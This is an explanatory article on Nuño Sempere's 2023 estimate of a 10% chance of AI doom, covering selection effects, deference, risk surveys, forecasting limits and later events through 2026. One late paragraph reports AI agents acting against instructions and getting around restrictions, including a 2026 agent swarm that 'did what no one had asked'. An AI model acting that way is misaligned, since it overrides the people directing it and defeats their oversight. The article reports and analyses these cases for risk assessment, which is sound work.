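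He is probably right about the outside world, which matters to anyone who treats the general lack of concern as evidence of safety. But this doesn't make the available arguments more balanced. An academic who has good reasons for scepticism but ignores the subject for the sake of a career never writes those reasons down, which makes the selection effect worse. The two pressures don't cancel out for an individual either, because someone who hears about AI mainly from colleagues in the Bay Area is under the pressure there. A reply to Bensinger, probably by Sempere, said that the community may be good at resisting ordinary social pressure and still be bad at resisting its own on the subject of AI.

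### The honesty of the persuaders

Sempere considered it legitimate to "update on virtue", that is, to give people's arguments more or less weight according to how honest they seem and whether they want to inform or to control. On that basis, he lowered his estimate because of experiences around the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clearer thinking, and ESPR, a rationality camp for young people in which he had taken part. He thought that some of the people involved would go to great lengths to convince others that AI was important, and he was uneasy about how far the camp had isolated its participants. An ESPR instructor replied that the camp had separated from CFAR after 2019 and had been trying to reduce these problems. Sempere added this correction to his post and said that his update was personal and might not generalise.

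Other people's experiences differed. Bensinger had attended two CFAR workshops, in 2013 and 2018, and neither seemed dishonest to him. He had also heard conflicting stories about the organisation.

A speaker's honesty matters most when listeners must take something on trust, such as whether the speaker has left out the best objections. It matters less when they can check an argument themselves, since a manipulative person can repeat a sound argument. Sempere's experience was therefore a reason to rely less on what those particular people had told him, but it is a weak reason for anyone who learned the arguments elsewhere to lower their risk estimates.

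### Whom Sempere would trust

Deference means moving one's probability towards someone else's because of who they are, regardless of their arguments. Sempere said that one way he could still change his mind was by deferring to people he trusted independently, such as Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics.

Independence matters here because a community's praise for its own thinkers can't serve as a check on the community. If Sempere trusted Gwern because he had judged Gwern's work for himself, Gwern's opinion would add some evidence. But Gwern has long contributed to LessWrong, which Sempere named as part of the group whose views he was reacting against. Sempere may have come to trust Gwern independently of that group even if it shaped Gwern's opinions. The post does not give an estimate by Gwern.

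People who build AI for a living seem like a more natural check. Sempere wanted to know what impression they form just from working with the best models, but many of them may already have absorbed the AI safety community's concerns. Sempere thought it might be possible to separate the two influences but didn't know how. One commenter thought the community should pay more attention to the many capable engineers at Google who aren't worried. If Bensinger is right about incentives, though, their lack of worry isn't an independent impression either.

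Another problem with surveys of researchers is that the wording can greatly change the answers. When AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, asked machine learning researchers when machines would have a 50% chance of matching people at every task, the median answer was 40 years. Researchers who were first asked about particular occupations, and then about all occupations, put it 90 years away.

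### Deferring at a discount

A staff member at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, commented that they found the arguments of worried experts fairly persuasive. They arrived at a lower but still substantial probability, then reduced it further because of concerns like Sempere's, to about a 5% existential risk from AI this century. The commenter called this deferring "at a discount", and doubted that Sempere's post gave people at 5% much reason to go lower, since they had already allowed for such concerns. That seems right, and Sempere's own estimate was higher, at 10%.

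The commenter also saw that the practice could reward exaggeration. Suppose researchers believe the risk is 40% and their readers halve every number they hear. Researchers who say 40% leave their readers believing 20%, so they would have to say 80% to get readers to 40%. If readers notice the inflation and start dividing by four, they will turn an honest estimate of 40% into 10%. Another commenter agreed that the incentive could exist but saw no sign that anyone was acting on it. Bensinger thought MIRI had more often understated its worry.

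A more immediate difficulty is deciding how much to discount the experts' estimates. One reader suspected that people say 5% when they mean that they can't rule doom out, and asked why they hadn't chosen one in a thousand. Without a rule for how much to subtract, people can easily settle on whatever number their friends consider respectable. Discounting is still better than accepting the experts' figures unchanged, particularly when many of those figures rest on the same few arguments and so provide much less evidence than independent opinions would.

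### How common the high estimates are

Sempere was arguing against estimates of 70% or 80%, and had recently met someone at a social event who put the probability of doom by 2070 at 96%. Even in 2023, a commenter objected that most people working on AI safety were well below 80%. A February 2026 survey supports the commenter's claim. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees before the event for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and nine people (15%) said 70% or more.

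Fewer respondents would probably give 70% to an AI catastrophe alone, because the question covered every cause. One respondent expected most of the extinction risk to come from events such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. The question also counted any permanent loss of human power, which some respondents thought might still leave a good future. One of them put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

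The organisers acknowledged that the sample probably leaned towards people who already took these risks seriously. A critic in the comments thought the summit represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. Another named groups outside the summit's main circle, including MIRI and Pause AI, which would probably have raised the average, and academic machine learning researchers, who would probably have lowered it.

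No respondent at the summit gave a figure below 5%. In an earlier forecasting tournament that included experts and superforecasters, the middle 90% of estimates that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. Extinction is a narrower outcome, which explains some of the difference at the low end. But the summit's results also fit the Samotsvety members' account of selection, since someone who puts the risk at one in a million is unlikely to attend a summit about it.

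## Later statements and the evidence that would change the estimate

At the end of his January 2023 post, Sempere named three ways he could still change his mind about AI. He could predict AI progress and see which ways of thinking produced the best predictions. He could investigate for himself, for instance by using the most advanced models. Or he could defer to people he trusted independently, such as Gwern.

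None of these relies on other people's arguments about how AI would cause a catastrophe. Sempere admitted that he might have made himself unable to learn from such arguments, which would leave him playing in a "perhaps-unnecessary hard mode". This risk comes from his own point about selection effects, because someone who applies it strictly will ignore correct arguments along with false ones. He feared that the same effects would shape the replies to his post, since he had spent a few days on it and the AI safety community could easily spend several weeks arguing against it.

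Predictions test views about the speed of AI progress better than they test views about doom. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of reaching some milestone within a year under one view and a 20% chance under another. If AI reaches the milestone, the odds shift threefold in favour of the first view. But two people can expect the same progress and disagree about whether a powerful AI system would turn on its makers, and no milestone of this kind will settle that disagreement.

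Using the models also provides only limited evidence. On LessWrong, Sempere mentioned extracting all the Google documents from his browser history, summarising them automatically and asking for his blind spots. Use like this shows what a model can do for a cooperative user, but much less about how a more capable model would behave if it had a chance to gain power.

### The April 2023 review of Epoch's method

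Three months after the post, Sempere assessed a new way of estimating when AI will reach human level. As Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, explained, the method treats a language model as a mimic. If a judge needs to read several scientific papers to tell a model's work from a talented scientist's, the model can probably do that scientist's research. To predict how good a mimic a larger model would be, Epoch's researchers used a scaling law:

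L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, its average error in predicting text. N is the number of adjustable values in the network, and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that no model can remove, because human text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, and the model's text becomes harder to tell from a person's.

Sempere found the approach elegant and recommended publication. But researchers can estimate E only by fitting it to past results together with A, B, α and β, and he recalled the joke that four parameters are enough to fit an elephant. He had no strong opinion on whether the law fits past data too closely, and expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether it would continue to hold. He also noted again that telltale quirks could complicate the judge's task.

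He described the method's result as a conditional forecast of an upper limit on the computing power needed for transformative AI. It is an upper limit because AI could transform the world before it could imitate people this well. In January he had asked forecasters to separate a model's output from their overall probability. Here he did so with somebody else's model, without adding a probability of his own.

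### Why AI is hard to forecast

Sempere explained his doubts about the first route, prediction, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (November 2023), which he wrote with early input from Misha Yagudin. Forecasters get little feedback on distant questions, and they may pick up habits that work only over short periods. For example, "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a useful rule for the next six months but could be a bad one for the next thirty years.

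Forecasters who predict no change can have excellent records until something changes. Sempere's example was a world in which a pandemic or other large catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, or one every 50 years on average. Someone who always says 0% has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of a perfect record after ten years, and will then look better than someone who correctly says 2%. Even after 50 years with one catastrophe, their Brier scores would barely differ, with squared errors adding up to 1.00 for the forecaster who said 0% and 0.98 for the one who said 2%.

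Sempere noted that Samotsvety was relatively bullish on transformative change from AI, while the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were more bearish. A forecaster can have an excellent record on short-term questions and still badly underestimate a rare disaster, so such a record does little to support very low estimates, such as the 0.12% from the sceptics in the institute's later collaboration. It does equally little to support Samotsvety's higher estimates, because Samotsvety earned its reputation on the same kind of question.

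Sempere found little evidence about how superforecasters do on long-range questions. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who made superforecasting famous, wrote in 2015 that the accuracy of experts in his earlier research fell towards chance about five years out. A 2023 paper was more encouraging, with experts achieving a Brier score of 0.07 on forecasts 25 years ahead. But those forecasts concerned what the paper called "slow-motion variables", where predicting little change is likely to do well, and AI may not change that slowly.

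The questions people care about most also resolve too late. Nobody can be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, and a forecaster who correctly predicts unimaginable wealth will win a prize that has lost most of its value. A high estimate may also lead people to reduce the danger, which would make the forecast look wrong. Asking how high the risk would be if nobody acted avoids that problem, but the question never resolves if people do act.

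Some pessimistic views are also difficult to assess because nothing can refute them before the catastrophe itself. Sempere thought the people who held them made too few predictions about the next few years to bet on. As evidence, he cited a series of conversations that MIRI published in late 2021, which "didn't result in a string of $100k bets". He found this disappointing but doubted that forecasting could do more than point it out.

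Vague terms are also a problem. Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of human-level AGI, and Sempere observed that "existential risk" can mean extinction or the loss of much of humanity's potential, which is itself hard to specify. His own 10% estimate for "doom" is vague in the same way. Precise definitions take a lot of work. Several overlapping questions can capture an idea better than one, but forecasters find near-identical questions dull.

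Sempere's deepest doubt was about Bayesian reasoning, in which people adjust the probability of each hypothesis as evidence arrives. This works only if the true hypothesis is among those they are considering. He suspected that in AI it often isn't, and pointed out that observers in general, and MIRI in particular, had failed to predict the rise of large language models. The same doubt applies to his own 10% estimate, because the missing hypothesis could be a reason why AI turns out to be safe, or a kind of catastrophe that neither he nor MIRI has imagined.

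Even so, Sempere concluded that forecasting "does OK" compared with other ways of making sense of AI, such as books, think-tank reports, mathematical models, online discussion and deference to well-known thinkers, none of which he considered great. He thought forecasting would do worse than a brilliant theorist who understood where AI was going, "perhaps" Eric Drexler on a good day, but might do better than pundits. He also thought switching to scenario planning could be a mistake, since scenarios may assume even more about the shape of the future.

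He suggested asking both short-term and long-term questions, and giving more weight on the long-term ones to people who did well on the short-term ones. He called this a "Faustian bargain" because skill may not carry over. He also suggested writing down competing hypotheses with explicit probabilities, adding new ones as they appear, and listening less to pundits whose views lead to bad predictions. He hoped this might help people anticipate developments six months to two years earlier, which would be useful but is a more modest aim than forecasting doom.

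He also complained that forecasting pays badly, so hobbyists spend little time on each question and leave as their careers advance. AI may solve that problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the institute now uses several advanced language models to forecast catastrophic risks automatically, and that the best models are approaching superforecasters' accuracy. However, automating the forecasts still doesn't provide feedback on events decades away.

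### A different 10% in October 2024

In October 2024 Samotsvety published estimates of how likely various calamities were to directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. The estimate for AI was 10%, which matches Sempere's 2023 estimate of doom only by coincidence.

Six forecasters answered the question about AI, giving 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%. The geometric mean of their odds is about 0.108, or a probability of 9.7%, while the simple average is 17.3%. The two lowest answers lower the combined figure considerably. Dropping the highest and lowest answers, as Lifland did in 2022, would have raised it to 11%.

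A million deaths, about one person in 8,000, is a far lower threshold than an existential catastrophe. One forecaster counted wars fought with AI and deliberate misuse as well as takeover. An event could count in several categories. For example, an AI-designed biological weapon used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. The question covers ten years, whereas Sempere's estimate of doom has no time limit.

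Seven people, including Sempere, contributed to the exercise, but there are only six answers on AI, all anonymous, so his may not be among them. Some forecasters explained their reasoning in anonymous comments. One put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 40%, and the chance of a million deaths from AI at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it didn't. That gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%, the highest answer. Another wavered between 0.2% and 20% and considered taking the geometric mean, which is 2%.

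Matching an answer to Sempere's view of doom would not work either. Someone who puts doom at 10% could say 1% here if they expected the danger to come after 2034, or 40% if they thought AI would probably contribute to a terrible war that humanity would survive.

Sempere did sign the conclusions. War had the highest combined estimate, at 23%, and he was struck by how much his circles neglected it. The forecasters also gave 21% to calamities missing from their list, the kind of threat Sentinel had paid most attention to. His concern about risks other than AI had evidently not lessened since 2023.

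### Statements from 2025 and 2026

Sentinel publishes a weekly brief with forecasts from its team. In August 2025 it set its alert status to green, meaning it saw no signs of a global catastrophe in the short term. It also gave Meta an 8% chance of having the most capable general-purpose AI at the end of that year. Sempere (2026) reported in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* that in April 2026 the forecasters gave a 14% chance, with a range of 5% to 25%, that a cyberattack or series of attacks would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year. The forecast came amid concern about Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

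These questions resolve within about a year, so they provide feedback that forecasts of doom don't. But the forecasts come from a group and concern narrower events, and one can't soundly derive Sempere's personal estimate of doom from them.

In a brief Bluesky post on 17 November, Sempere (2025) wrote that some people badly want particular AI threat models to be right, and "kind of bend evidence to fit their notions". He called this dangerous and unwise, without naming anyone. In 2023 he had suspected that selection affects which evidence comes to light on each side, as well as which arguments people start with. The later post suggests he still had this concern.

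Two months earlier, after a conversation about loss of control, he had remarked that Paraguay does fine without ruling the world. This bears on Carlsmith's last premise, that permanently losing power would be an existential catastrophe. Lowering that premise's probability from 95% to 50% would cut Carlsmith's 2021 estimate from about 5% to 2.7%. But a weak country's safety depends on how its stronger neighbours behave, and Paraguay lost a large part of its population in the 1860s in a war against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay. The comparison shows that a group can live well without ruling, but not that AI systems with unintended goals would leave people alone.

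Later that month Sempere wrote that humans recombine their traits too slowly, and that it was "very unclear" how they would avoid becoming obsolete "over the epochs". He didn't mention AI or extinction. The remark resembles his earlier position, in which he agreed that unlimited intelligence would eventually be dangerous but was unsure when.

Sempere is not known to have given a personal probability of doom since his 10% in January 2023. In August 2025 he expected to move away from forecasting particular events and perhaps into financing growth in developing countries, but he was still publishing Sentinel's forecasts in April 2026.

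### The 2023 doubts in December 2026

Events since 2023 allow at least a partial test of Sempere's doubts. He does not seem to have published one himself, so what follows is an outside interpretation and may not match his present view.

In January 2023 Samotsvety gave AGI, defined by the hostile Turing test, a 10% chance of arriving by 2026. No system appears to have passed that test, but this is only slight evidence against the group. If AGI did not arrive in time, that favours a forecaster who said 1% over one who said 10% by a ratio of only 1.1 (0.99 to 0.90), whereas its arrival would have favoured the one who said 10% by a ratio of 10.

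The test also misses much of what has happened, as Sempere warned it might. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, including AI research. This counts against his 2023 view that AGI was not particularly likely soon, and makes a 40% chance of affordable APS systems by 2070 look too low. Self-improvement, one of the older worries he thought might not apply to deep learning, also becomes more relevant, although people still direct much of the work.

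A higher chance of APS systems does not necessarily mean a proportionally higher chance of doom. Keeping the 25% maximum that Sempere's figures implied, and raising the chance of arrival by 2070 from 40% to 90%, would give 22.5%. But if he already expected the systems to arrive after 2070, an earlier date mainly changes when the danger comes, unless people would have been better prepared with the extra decades.

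AI agents have also acted against instructions or got around restrictions in documented cases. *Is there a 10% chance that AI will kill us all?* (Llaneras, 2026) discusses a swarm of agents that "did what no one had asked" in the summer of 2026. Such cases weaken the reassurance that Sempere drew from GPT-3. Like GPT-3, agents may do what their training reinforced, but training that rewards finishing a task can also reward getting around whatever stands in the way.

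The same cases also fit his expectation that dangers would appear early in limited, less harmful forms. People can study these failures before AI systems become more powerful. The important uncertainty, which Bensinger raised in his 2023 reply to Sempere, is whether they will learn enough in time.

Selection is still a problem with reported incidents, but a smaller one than with arguments. Researchers and journalists look for misbehaviour, and a list of incidents leaves out the tasks that agents completed without trouble, so it can mislead readers about how often agents misbehave. Investigators can still check from records whether a particular agent did what people say it did.

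These incidents don't show how many further steps separate an agent that breaks a rule from a permanent loss of humanity's potential, so they give little reason to revise Sempere's suspicion that doom is conjunctive, meaning that several things would all have to happen. They also provide little evidence about whether today's concepts will make sense in thirty years, or whether social pressure in the Bay Area distorts people's estimates.

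Deferring to others gives no clear answer either. In September 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The Forecasting Research Institute noted the same month that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades, while experts put an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Which of these views should change Sempere's estimate depends on whom he trusts independently, and he named only Gwern.
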